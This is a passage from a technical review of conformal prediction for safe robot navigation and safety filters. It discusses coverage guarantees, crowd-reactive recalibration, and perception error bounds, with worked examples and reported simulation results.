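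Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 throws per setting. At ε = 0.05, the drone avoided the frisbee in every run in which its optimisation remained solvable, and it kept about a third less distance from the frisbee than a planner that assumed Gaussian errors. But the optimisation remained solvable in only 80.9% of runs, compared with 97.6% for the Gaussian planner. At ε = 0.025, the figures were 83.8% and 97.1%. Both the success rates and the theorem exclude the runs in which the optimisation failed. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when γ is too large, like the jump after the miss in the example.

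### Adjusting the robot's caution

A wrong forecast matters only if it affects what the robot does. Someone who turns unexpectedly on the far side of a square will enlarge an adaptive planner's discs everywhere, even though the robot was never going near them. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore drop the regions and adjust a single number λ that controls how boldly the planner acts:

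λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t).

Here ℓ_t is the loss from the latest decision (between 0 and 1), ε is now the permitted average loss, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The robot becomes more cautious after a large loss and less cautious after a small one.

The guarantee requires the planner to be "eventually safe". There must be a value λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. The K steps give the robot time to brake or turn. The average loss after t steps is then at most

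ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

If η = 0.1, K = 10 and λ starts 1 above the safe value, the excess is at most 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 1,000. A safe value may not exist in a dense crowd, because even a robot that stands still can be in someone's way.

They tested this on a recording of a busy university campus from the Stanford Drone Dataset, with a simulated robot crossing the scene. The weight on keeping away from people rose when the nearest person was less than 2 m away and fell otherwise. Each row below is one crossing:

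| Planner | η or γ | Time to goal | Average distance to nearest person | Smallest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal regions | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Adjusts caution | 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusts caution | 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Adjusts caution | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
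| Always very cautious | – | Never | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

Adjusting the robot's caution directly made it faster, and it had no collisions when η was 100 or more. In the third row, the robot hit someone although its average distance was well above the 2 m target, so meeting the target on average does not rule out collisions. The adaptive regions sometimes grew too slowly for the robot to swerve, and sometimes grew so large that it had to stop, and then people walked into it.

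*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates a lower bound on a car's actual clearance along the trajectory it selects, so errors in forecasts of distant vehicles matter only if they reduce that clearance. The method scores each drive by its worst planning window, as KnowNo scores each episode by its worst step. The guarantee applies to a new drive rather than only to a long-run average, provided that the new drive is exchangeable with the calibration drives and the car selects its trajectories by the same procedure in all of them.

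### Discs, ellipses and several possible futures

A disc allows for equal errors in all directions, but a forecaster may be much less certain how fast someone will walk than which way. If errors reach 1.2 m along the path and 0.3 m across it, a disc has to cover 4.5 m², while an ellipse with those half-lengths covers 1.1 m². Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, learn the shape from each pedestrian's past forecast errors. The score is

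√(eᵀS⁻¹e),

where e is the latest error as a vector and S is a matrix that describes the direction and proportions of the ellipse. They scale S to have determinant 1, so it affects only the shape, and an adaptive threshold sets the size. In the example, S stretches the ellipse by a factor of 2 along the path and shrinks it by half across it, and the threshold is 0.6.

The ellipses were 60% smaller than adaptive discs on average (0.35 m² versus 0.89 m²) and contained the pedestrian more often. Yet both fell short of their 90% target when pedestrians moved differently from those in training. For one-step forecasts in a crossing crowd, coverage averaged 81.4% for ellipses and 76.7% for discs, and at one point during the runs was 74.0% and 52.3%, respectively. One reason is a cap on the size of the regions, which keeps the robot able to move but removes the coverage guarantee.

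Li and colleagues use the regions as penalties in training a policy instead of as constraints in MPC. In a simulated 12 × 12 m area with 20 people, the policy reached its goal in 97.8% of runs and collided in 2.2% when the crowd behaved as in training. With unfamiliar crowds, and the same training for both shapes, the results were:

| Change in the crowd | Success, discs | Success, ellipses | Collisions, discs | Collisions, ellipses |
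|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cross the robot's route | 72.3% | 77.7% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| People merge into its route | 80.6% | 84.8% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| People suddenly speed up | 74.5% | 75.4% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The last difference is within the variation between training runs. Ellipses helped most where the errors had a clear direction, but even then the robot hit someone in about one run in five. The crossing pedestrians walked at about 1.8 m/s, which was faster than the robot's top speed. Pedestrians in training walked at roughly 1 m/s.

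A single ellipse also covers too much ground if a pedestrian might turn left or right. Suppose that in three seconds the pedestrian will be within 0.4 m of one of two points, which lie 2 m to the left and 2 m to the right of where they would be if they kept straight on. One disc centred between the points needs a radius of 2.4 m and covers 18 m², mostly ground where the pedestrian will not be, while two discs of radius 0.4 m cover 1 m² in total. The two discs can be calibrated by using the distance from the pedestrian's actual position to the nearest forecast point as the score, and the usual proof applies.

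*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this with three ellipses for forecasts of a vehicle's position, and its regions were much smaller than the best single ellipse. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same for unions of boxes around 12-step paths, at about 90% coverage. On one standard pedestrian scene, the union's volume was smaller than a single box's by a factor of 10^9.5, or 2.5 for each of the 24 coordinates in a 12-step path. On a scene called HOTEL, however, another method's union was even smaller, by a factor of about 1.4 per coordinate.

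These savings come mostly at longer look-ahead times, because in an eighth of a second someone who will turn left has hardly moved away from the path of someone who will turn right. For a robot whose safety proof relies on the MPC theorem, using several regions per pedestrian therefore adds little to the proof, but it leaves more room for a plan.

### When the regions block every path

A robot freezes when the regions it has to avoid leave no way through. Suppose a pedestrian is forecast to walk down the middle of a corridor 3 m wide. The centre of a robot with a radius of 0.3 m can be at most 1.2 m from the middle, and it has to stay at least 0.5 m plus the disc's radius away from the forecast position. A disc with a radius above 0.7 m therefore blocks the corridor. If the radius grows by 0.15 m per step, this happens from the fifth step onwards. Planning fewer steps ahead would avoid the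 largest discs, but the robot might then brake too late.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, separate the search for a plan from the safety check. Their MPC treats the regions as penalties, so it always returns a plan. A second component then checks whether the plan keeps the required distance from every calibrated region. If it doesn't, the robot tries a short list of alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none of them passes, it brakes anyway and records the step as uncertified. The guarantee includes these failures:

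share of steps too close to someone ≤ ε + r_T + share of steps with an untracked pedestrian + share of uncertified steps.

This guarantee is more realistic than one that assumes a solution always exists, but it is again an average over steps and can be weak. The term r_T comes from the adaptive calibration and shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the method's saturation constant is 1, r_T is still 0.23 after 1,000 steps. The method also combines the errors for all pedestrians into one score, the square root of the sum of their squares. If 12 forecasts are each off by 0.2 m, the score is 0.69 m, whereas using the largest error would give 0.2 m. The regions therefore tend to grow with the crowd, when the robot has the least free space.

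The simulated robot nevertheless did well. It crossed a 10 × 10 m area against, across or within a crowd, with ten trials for each type of crowd at each density. The forecaster had trained on recordings of real pedestrians, but the crowds were simulated. Added up over the three types of crowd, the results compare as follows with MPPI, a planner that averages over many sampled trajectories:

| Pedestrians | Reached goal, CoCoNav | Trials with a collision, CoCoNav | Reached goal, MPPI | Trials with a collision, MPPI |
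|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 of 30 | 0 | 26 of 30 | 2 |
| 8 | 27 of 30 | 1 | 11 of 30 | 4 |
| 12 | 26 of 30 | 1 | 10 of 30 | 20 |

A trial can count as both a success and a collision. An MPC using Dixit and colleagues' adaptive regions rarely hit anyone but often ran out of time. Against an oncoming crowd of eight, it took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached the goal within the time limit. In a crowd of eight moving in all directions, it reached the goal in only two of ten trials because its regions repeatedly grew until the optimisation had no solution.

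Ten trials per setting is very few. In that last setting, CoCoNav collided in one trial of ten in the main comparison and in two of ten in a later one. The check had a modest effect, increasing the crossing time from 26.8 to 28.8 seconds and the average closest distance to a person from 0.52 to 0.56 m. Twelve people in 100 m² is also not especially dense. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds neither report controlled densities nor test at densities beyond those used in development, so it is unclear how well their success rates apply at other densities.

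### Robots among recorded pedestrians

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, placed a simulated robot in ETH and UCY, two standard collections of pedestrian recordings. Their forecasters predict a Gaussian distribution for each future position, and they change the training so that its confidence regions contain the right share of actual positions. The region within one standard deviation, for example, should contain 39% of them. They don't use conformal prediction, arguing that it needs calibration data that small pedestrian collections can't spare.

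They combined four forecasters with the same MPC and compared the usual training with their own. Averaged over the forecasters, the results were:

| Scene | Scenarios | Success, usual | Success, calibrated | Collisions, usual | Collisions, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 44 | 84.5% | 89.3% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| HOTEL | 64 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| ZARA | 108 | 79.5% | 82.5% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
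| UNIV | 52 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 21.0% | 14.8% |

Calibrated training raised the success rate in 10 of the 16 combinations of forecaster and scene and lowered it in five. Collisions fell most in UNIV, the most crowded scene. With either kind of training, the robot froze in at most 7% of scenarios for any combination, but it often took longer routes with the calibrated forecasts. The scenarios are not fully independent, because each 16-second extract supplies four of them and neighbouring extracts overlap by half.

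The two kinds of calibration can be combined. A team with enough data could use the distance from the Gaussian's mean, relative to its predicted spread, as a nonconformity score. The regions would keep the forecaster's shapes, and the threshold would restore the coverage guarantee. Neither kind of calibration would establish how many of these collisions would happen on a real street, because the recorded pedestrians don't react to the robot, whereas real people can step aside.

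## When the robot's plan changes the behaviour it forecasts

The MPC theorem in the previous section assumes that pedestrians don't react to the robot. Real pedestrians slow down, step aside or hurry across, depending on how a car approaches. Recordings of pedestrians around a car therefore show reactions to one way of driving. Calibrating on those recordings gives a radius. When the planner uses that radius, the car keeps a different distance from pedestrians, and they react differently. The forecast errors change, so the radius no longer matches them. Recalibrating gives a new radius, which changes the driving again.

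A new building or a new crowd shifts the distribution from outside. Here the robot causes the shift itself, every time its controller changes.

### The line of the proof that fails

Suppose a car passes a pedestrian in N calibration runs, always under the same policy, and the errors give a threshold q̂. The car then switches to a policy that keeps the required distance plus q̂ from the forecast position. The safety argument goes like this:

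1. The new error is equally likely to hold any of the N + 1 ranks among the old errors and itself.
2. It is therefore at most q̂ with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. Whenever it is at most q̂, the car keeps the required distance.

The last line depends only on geometry, so it holds however the pedestrian behaves. The first line fails because the N old errors come from people reacting to the old policy, while the new error comes from someone reacting to the new policy.

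If the old errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.9 m. If the new policy makes everyone stray 0.3 m further from the forecast, the errors lie between 0.3 and 1.3 m, and coverage drops to about 60%. More calibration runs under the old policy would not raise coverage.

The shift can also make the regions too large. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that react to one another and calibrated the regions once, on runs in which no vehicle used them. With two vehicles, only 0.3% of positions fell outside the regions, against a target of 15%, and the robot took long detours or got stuck. But with three vehicles that all used calibrated regions, 40.4% of positions fell outside, against a target of 10%.

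### Recalibrating until the radius settles

Binny and Dixit address this by repeating the calibration. In each round, the robot drives with the current radius, the team records how the others respond, and the forecast errors determine the next radius.

Suppose the new radius is always 0.6 m plus half the old one. Starting from zero, the radii are 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and so on, approaching 1.2 m. When the car uses 1.2 m, people react in a way that leads to forecast errors whose threshold is again 1.2 m. Calibration and use then involve the same behaviour, so the ordinary coverage proof applies. It doesn't apply at the earlier radii. For example, a car that uses a radius of 0.6 m would need one of 0.9 m.

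The rounds converge in this example because a difference between two radii halves each time. In general, Binny and Dixit require

L_MPC × L_CP < 1,

where L_MPC is the most that the distribution of runs can move when the radius changes by one unit, and L_CP is the most that the radius can move when the distribution of runs does. They measure the distance between two distributions by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If the product is below 1, the map is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point, which the rounds approach from any start.

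They argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions, but a threshold can jump even when the errors barely change on average. Suppose 90% of errors are 0.2 m, 10% are 1.2 m, and ε = 0.1. The threshold is 0.2 m, ignoring the correction for sample size. If one error in a hundred then grows from 0.2 to 1.2 m, the errors change by only 0.01 m on average, but the threshold rises by 1 m to 1.2 m, so L_CP would have to be 100.

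In their simulations, they compared one calibration on 1,000 runs with four rounds of 250. A third version also retrained the forecaster in every round:

| Method | Success, two vehicles | Misses (target 15%) | Success, three vehicles | Misses (target 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | 57.0% | – | 24.5% | – |
| One calibration | 90.5% | 0.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Repeated calibration | 96.5% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
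| Repeated, with retraining | 97.0% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

The paper's reported gain of up to 9.6% in success rate is the relative difference between 88.5% and 97.0%, or 8.5 percentage points. That gain depended on retraining, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover. With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining did not achieve a higher success rate than calibrating once, though its miss rate was much closer to the target. After four rounds, its radii were changing little enough to meet the stopping rule, but they began to oscillate when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. Because the radii had not settled, the guarantee for the fixed point doesn't apply to that result.

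The early rounds are also too dangerous for a street, though acceptable in a simulator. With two vehicles, the loop started without regions and had collisions in 42.5% of runs. Two rounds later, 6.5% of runs still had collisions.

### Adding the effect of the next plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, obtain a guarantee for every round, not just the last. They start with a radius large enough to be safe and reduce it only as far as they can justify.

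The car follows a plan π, a fixed sequence of control inputs for the whole run, and the forecast of the pedestrian's path is also fixed. The score of a run is its largest forecast error, so a score of at most r means that the pedestrian's path stays inside a tube of radius r around the forecast. The planner searches for the plan with the lowest objective value that keeps the car a safe distance from every path inside the tube.

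Now imagine the same pedestrian, with the same starting point and intentions, meeting the car under two different plans. If people's reactions are limited, there is a number β such that

largest change in the pedestrian's position ≤ β × largest change in the car's control inputs.

The score can't change by more than the pedestrian's position does. If q is the calibrated threshold under the old plan, anyone whose error was at most q under that plan has an error of at most

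q + β × (change of plan)

under the new one. The old error is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε, so the new error stays within the larger bound with at least the same probability. This repairs the failed line of the proof, because the ranks now compare old runs only with other old runs.

One circle remains, since the change of plan depends on the radius that the team is trying to choose. Let L_U be the most that the best plan can change per metre of radius. The product κ = β × L_U then limits how far the pedestrian can move per metre of change in the radius, and the new radius has to satisfy

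r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|.

The smallest solution for κ < 1 is

r_new = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old,

r_new = (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ) if q > r_old.

Suppose the old radius is 2 m, the new runs give a threshold of 1 m, and κ = 0.25. The next radius is (1 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 1.2 m. Shrinking the radius by 0.8 m can add at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 m to the error in the pedestrian's forecast position, so the new radius covers the 1 m threshold plus this increase. Simple recalibration would have set the radius to 1 m, with no margin for the pedestrian's reaction. If the threshold is still 1 m in the next round, the radius falls to 1.04 m.

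The radius can also grow. Starting from a radius of 1 m with a threshold of 1.3 m, the second formula gives a new radius of 1.4 m. If κ were 1 or more, no radius would satisfy the inequality in this case, because each extra metre of radius could add at least a metre of error.

A slower version of the method does not need L_U. It runs the planner at many candidate radii and picks the smallest radius that is at least q plus β times the actual change in the plan.

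The resulting guarantee is calibration-conditional. With probability at least 1 − δ, the next plan, if the planner finds one, keeps the required distance in at least a fraction 1 − ε of runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the cautious square-root formula from the first section, which selects the 939th smallest score for 1,000 runs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. But each round has its own δ, and over 20 rounds these add up to 1, so there is no guarantee that all the rounds are safe. Setting δ to 0.0025 would limit the total to 0.05 and move the threshold only to the 955th score.

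### A pedestrian who steps back

In their first simulation, a pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and is pushed away from the car at up to 1 m/s, more strongly the closer it comes. The forecaster deliberately ignores this reaction. The target was 90%, with 1,000 runs per round and 50 time steps per run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the radius:

| Method | Recalibrates every round | Allows for the change of plan | Share of paths inside the tube |
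|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, by search | Yes | Yes | Meets the target |
| Their method, by formula | Yes | Yes | Meets the target |
| Simple recalibration | Yes | No | Near zero in early rounds, then recovers |
| Threshold from the first round | No | Yes | Near zero |
| Threshold from pedestrians who don't react | No | No | Near zero |

With both versions of the method, the radius shrank and settled near 0.78 m, compared with about 0.54 m for the two methods without recalibration. A threshold from the first round is too small because the car starts with a large radius, so it stays far away and the pedestrian hardly reacts. As the radius shrinks, the car comes closer and the forecast errors grow.

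Coverage fell to near zero, rather than to 60% as in the earlier example, because these pedestrians are almost identical. Random noise moves them by only about 0.11 m in each direction over a whole run, so a modest shift pushes nearly every path out of the tube. Coverage would probably fall less with a more varied crowd.

These figures measure whether the pedestrian stayed in the tube, not whether the car hit anyone. The pedestrian in this simulation always moves away from the car, so forecasting errors tend to increase the distance between them. A pedestrian who stepped towards the car or froze in front of it would be a harder test.

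### Quadcopters that avoid everyone

In the second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others using a safety filter, which changes a proposed action as little as needed to keep the robot in a safe state. With the paper's method, the tube radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one round and about 1 m after five, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal. More than 90% of paths stayed inside the tubes.

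No collisions occurred with any method, including simple recalibration and the fixed radii of about 1.3 m. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other five quadcopters having trained together in a group where all of them avoided collisions. They therefore kept clear of the sixth quadcopter too, and their behaviour changed little when its radius did. The study therefore shows that the method can safely reduce an excessive radius, but not that the correction for reactions prevents collisions.

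The guarantee for all five quadcopters together is also weaker than intended. The researchers calibrated each one separately and used the largest of the five thresholds. If each quadcopter leaves its tube in 10% of runs, at least one of the five could do so in up to 50%. The cautious formula made up for this in practice. With 200 runs, it selects the 198th score, so each quadcopter leaves its tube in about 1.5% of runs on average, and at least one of the five does so in at most 7.5%.

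### What the team has to know in advance

The method needs an upper limit, β, on how strongly people react, and this has to be derived or estimated. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from Lipschitz constants for the motion of the car and the pedestrian. Their formula compounds these constants at every time step, so β grows exponentially with the length of the run. For their own pedestrian, counting only distances of 0.8 m or more, the formula gives a β of about 190. By this bound, a change of 0.1 m/s in the car's speed could move the pedestrian 19 m in five seconds. They acknowledge that the bound can be far too cautious and suggest estimating β and L_U from trial plans at several radii. The chance of a bad estimate is then added to δ.

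Some reactions have no useful limit. A pedestrian may cross if the car seems slow enough and wait otherwise, so near the tipping point a tiny change in speed decides whether the person is on the kerb or in the road. The car's best plan can jump too, for example from passing on the left to passing on the right. The proof that L_U exists covers convex planning problems with a single best plan, so it does not cover problems where the car must stay outside a disc, because that constraint is not convex.

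The starting radius has to be safe before the team has any data on how people react to it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the car might follow. That is reasonable in open space, but a radius of 2 m would block the 3 m corridor in the previous section's example, so the car would have no first plan.

The team must also run the same situation repeatedly, because the proof compares plans from the same starting point. Twenty rounds of 1,000 runs mean 20,000 encounters at one crossing. In each one, the car follows its plan without reacting to where the pedestrian actually goes. These requirements suit a simulator, or perhaps a warehouse robot on a fixed route, better than a car in traffic.

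Safety in each round requires κ < 1 when the team uses the formula, but the proof that the radius converges requires κ < 1/3. The quadcopter study used κ = 0.6, which the proof doesn't cover. The stricter limit comes from rounds in which the radius grows, because such a round can multiply the radius's distance from the fixed point by up to 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 3 for κ = 0.6. A round in which the radius shrinks multiplies that distance by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75. With exact calibration, a radius that starts above the fixed point never falls below it, so only the second factor matters. The radius in the quadcopter study started far above the fixed point, which may be why it settled. Sampling errors could still push it below the fixed point and cause a larger swing back.

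Limits on reactions are easier to justify when the other agents are robots whose controllers the engineers designed. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the same correction to safety margins for robot teams. For two types of drone carrying a load together, they derived gains of 0.106 and 0.324 from the control equations, and no pair of simulated missions exceeded those gains.

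For a formation of ground robots and drones, Cherenson and Panagou used gains of about 10. With a gain of 10, the shrinking formula closes only one-eleventh of the gap between the old margin and the new threshold each round. The correction still helped, because without it coverage fell below the 90% target and more robots hit obstacles after the first update. Calibrating each robot without accounting for changes in the others' margins also left the drones' coverage below the target after the fifth round.

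A further extension replaces the fixed plan with a controller that responds to the robot's current state. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the error in a model of the robot's own motion, and gives a simple example of what happens without the correction. A robot must keep its position at or above zero. Its model predicts that a positive command moves it up, but the command actually moves it down. During calibration, the robot always receives a negative command, so it moves up and every run is safe. The new controller uses the same wrong model with a large margin for the measured error. Near zero, it therefore sends a strong positive command, which grows with the measured error and drives the robot below zero.

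### Simulating the crowd's reaction before every move

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated runs in the real world by putting the loop inside the robot's planner. The robot first makes a plan as if its forecasts were perfect. It then simulates how the people around it would react to that plan, calibrates on the forecast errors in the simulation, and plans again with the resulting radii. After one to ten repetitions, it carries out the first steps of the last plan and starts again.

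The paper does offer a guarantee, but only if the loop has converged, meaning that the last plan causes the same human behaviour as the one before. The robot then keeps clear of n people over the next H steps with probability at least

1 − ε × n × H.

The main experiment used ε = 0.05, with ten people and five steps. The bound is therefore 1 − (10 × 5 × 0.05) = −1.5, which gives no guarantee. A 95% guarantee would need ε = 0.001 for each forecast, which requires at least 999 calibration errors. Huang and colleagues also pool errors across people and overlapping time windows, although these errors are not exchangeable. They stop the loop after a set number of repetitions, whether or not it has converged.

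They tested the method in 100 simulated crossings. In the results below, the robot carried out five steps of each plan before planning again. Coverage is the share of forecasts that stayed within their radii for all five steps, for which the target was 75%:

| Method | Coverage | Reached goal without collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radii, calibrated on crowds without a robot | 85% | 99% | 11.4 s |
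| Adaptive radii | 91% | 98% | 11.7 s |
| Simulated reactions, three repetitions | 93% | 98% | 11.1 s |
| No forecasts, same avoidance rule as the people | – | 99% | 17.5 s |

Simulating reactions raised coverage by eight points compared with fixed radii, and the robot was slightly faster but not measurably safer, since even the fixed radii exceeded the coverage target and nearly every crossing succeeded. As with the quadcopters, the simulated people were good at avoiding collisions themselves.

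One repetition worked about as well as three or ten. Huang and colleagues attribute this to using the same rule, ORCA, for the people in the robot's internal simulation and those in the test. Under this rule, everyone chooses a velocity that avoids collisions if the others do their share. The robot was therefore calibrated on an almost perfect model of the crowd it would meet. The researchers expect real people to require more repetitions. But if the simulator misrepresents how people react, more repetitions would only bring the radius closer to the right value for the simulated crowd.

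## Error bounds for learned perception and dynamics in safety filters

The previous two sections dealt with errors about other people and vehicles. A robot can also be wrong about its own situation, such as how far it is from a wall or how quickly it will stop. Engineers often allow for these errors in a safety filter, which checks each action the robot's controller proposes and changes it only as much as needed to keep the robot in a safe state. They use a filter because they can add one to any controller, including a learned one without guarantees.

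### Limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink

One kind of filter uses a function h of the robot's state x that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, h is the distance to the wall minus 0.5 m. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

change in h per second ≥ −a × h(x),

where a is a positive constant. Far from the wall, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition stays in one. If every safe state offers at least one action that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

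At every step, the filter solves for the action u that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖² among those that satisfy the condition. If a = 1 per second and the robot directly sets its speed v towards the wall, the condition becomes v ≤ h. At a distance of 2 m, the limit is 1.5 m/s, so the filter cuts a proposed 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s and leaves a proposed 1 m/s unchanged.

### Keeping a backup plan ready

A suitable h is harder to find for a robot with weak brakes or complicated motion, because h must account for everything the robot needs to do to stop in time. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) avoids this problem with a predictive safety filter. Before the robot takes a proposed action, the filter searches for a backup plan that starts with that action, satisfies all the constraints and ends in a set of states where a simple controller can keep the robot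 safe indefinitely. For the robot near the wall, these states could be those where it is standing still at least 0.5 m away.

If such a plan exists, the robot takes the proposed action. If not, the filter looks for the closest first action that allows one. If it finds no full-length plan, the robot continues with a shorter one similar to its last successful plan. With a perfect model and fixed obstacles, the robot always has a safe plan to follow once it has found its first one.

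A learned model of the robot's motion is imperfect, so the true path may differ from the planned one. Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the planned path with a tube that widens over time and contains the true path with a chosen probability, and they tighten the constraints by the tube's width. Conformal calibration is one way to set that width.

### A wall, a camera and a slippery floor

Suppose the robot near the wall estimates its distance with a camera and a neural network, and calibration gives an error bound of q̂ = 0.3 m. When the estimate is 2 m, the wall may be only 1.7 m away, so the filter lowers the speed limit from 1.5 m/s to 1.2 m/s. This reduction is the error bound times the speed limit's Lipschitz constant, which is 1 per second here. With a = 2, the constant would be 2 per second and the reduction would be 0.6 m/s.

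The floor may also be slippery. Suppose a learned model predicts how fast h will change, and its calibrated error bound is 0.2 m/s. The filter subtracts this from the predicted change in h, which lowers the speed limit by another 0.2 m/s:

| Distance reading | No correction | Perception error | Perception and motion errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0 |
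| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0 | −0.2 m/s |

A robot must stop 0.5 m from a wall, but its camera always overestimates the distance by 0.3 m. Without a correction, the robot stops when the camera reads 0.5 m, which puts it 0.2 m from the wall. With the perception correction, it stops at a reading of 0.8 m, which puts it at the required distance. If the camera is accurate, the corrected robot stops 0.3 m earlier than it needs to.

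The negative limit in the last row means the robot has to back away. A fixed bound of 0.2 m/s implies the robot might slide towards the wall even while its wheels are still, which is unlikely on a level floor. A bound of 10% of the commanded speed would be more realistic and would give a limit of 1.2/1.1, or 1.09 m/s, at a reading of 2 m.

By the union bound, the failure rates of the two error bounds add up.

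### Bounds that hold in every state

Before the conformal methods, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, used a worst-case bound on the perception error. Their filter requires

predicted change in h ≥ −a × h(x̂) + e_max × (L₁ + L₂ × ‖u‖),

where x̂ is the estimated state and e_max is the largest possible error. L₂ is the Lipschitz constant for the effect of the action on h, and L₁ combines the constants for everything else. In the wall example, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0. When L₂ is positive, stronger actions require a larger margin, because their effect depends on a state that the robot doesn't know exactly. If e_max is too large, no action may satisfy the condition.

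They tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. When they subtracted 0.2 from every measurement of its tilt, an ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. They then estimated position and tilt from camera images with a model trained on 800 labelled pictures, and again only the robust filter kept the vehicle safe.

The theorem needs an error bound for every safe state. Dean and colleagues assume one of the form

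error ≤ Lρ + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance ρ of the state, L measures how much the error can vary between neighbouring states, and σ measures the noise. With L = 1, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, keeping the error below 0.2 takes more than 25 examples near every state. States in which the filter can tolerate less error need more examples.

Such a bound holds wherever the filter sends the robot, which is its main advantage over a conformal bound. But nobody knows L and σ for a large neural network that processes camera images. Even in the Segway test, the error reached 0.201 in the run with the robust filter, slightly above the assumed maximum of 0.2. The Lipschitz constants were also estimated from the steepest slopes between grid points, which can underestimate them.

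### How the filter changes the errors

Conformal calibration replaces these unknown constants with measured errors, but the measurements come from the states the robot visited during calibration. Suppose a person drives the robot down the middle of corridors, and 95% of its distance errors are below 0.3 m. With the filter in place, a learned controller then takes corners tightly and often sees walls from close up and at a slant. If these make up half of all views, and only 70% of their errors are below 0.3 m, coverage falls from 95% to 82.5%.

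The filter makes this worse by responding to the errors. It slows the robot where the camera underestimates the distance and lets the robot continue where the camera overestimates it, so the robot comes closest to walls where its errors are most dangerous.

An error bound for one random state doesn't guarantee coverage of every state on a path. Scoring each calibration run by its worst step, as KnowNo does, would solve this problem. It wouldn't account for a new controller visiting different states, because the calibration runs would still follow the old controller's paths.

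In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) make the error bound depend on the robot's state and combine it with reachability analysis, which computes the states the robot could reach given its dynamics and controller. If each region of states has its own bound, a change in how often the robot visits each region matters less, although errors within a region can still change.

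### One score for a whole room

*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) removes the dependence on the controller for robots that navigate among static obstacles. Each calibration case is a whole room, and its score is the worst perception error over 2,000 sampled robot states. An extended version with the same title (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) defines this score as the smallest amount by which the predicted obstacles must grow so that, at every sampled state, they contain all the visible parts of the real ones.

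The threshold comes from the scores of about 400 rooms, with the same Beta formula and δ = 0.01 as in KnowNo. With probability at least 1 − ε, the enlarged obstacles in a new room are correct from all sampled states at once. This guarantee doesn't depend on the order in which the robot visits those states, so the team can change the planner or its settings without recalibrating.

The robot can also combine views from different places. If one view shows that a spot is free, the spot stays free on the map even if the enlarged obstacles cover it in another view. This is valid only because the guarantee covers all the views in a room at once. If each view were only guaranteed separately to be correct 95% of the time, errors from every view would accumulate on the map.

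The method needs a large margin because a single awkward view can determine a room's score. It enlarged the predicted boxes by 0.75 m, compared with 0.05 m for a version of conformal prediction that ignored the shift in visited states. If both sides of a gap move inwards by 0.75 m, a gap narrower than 1.5 m looks closed until the robot has seen it from other angles.

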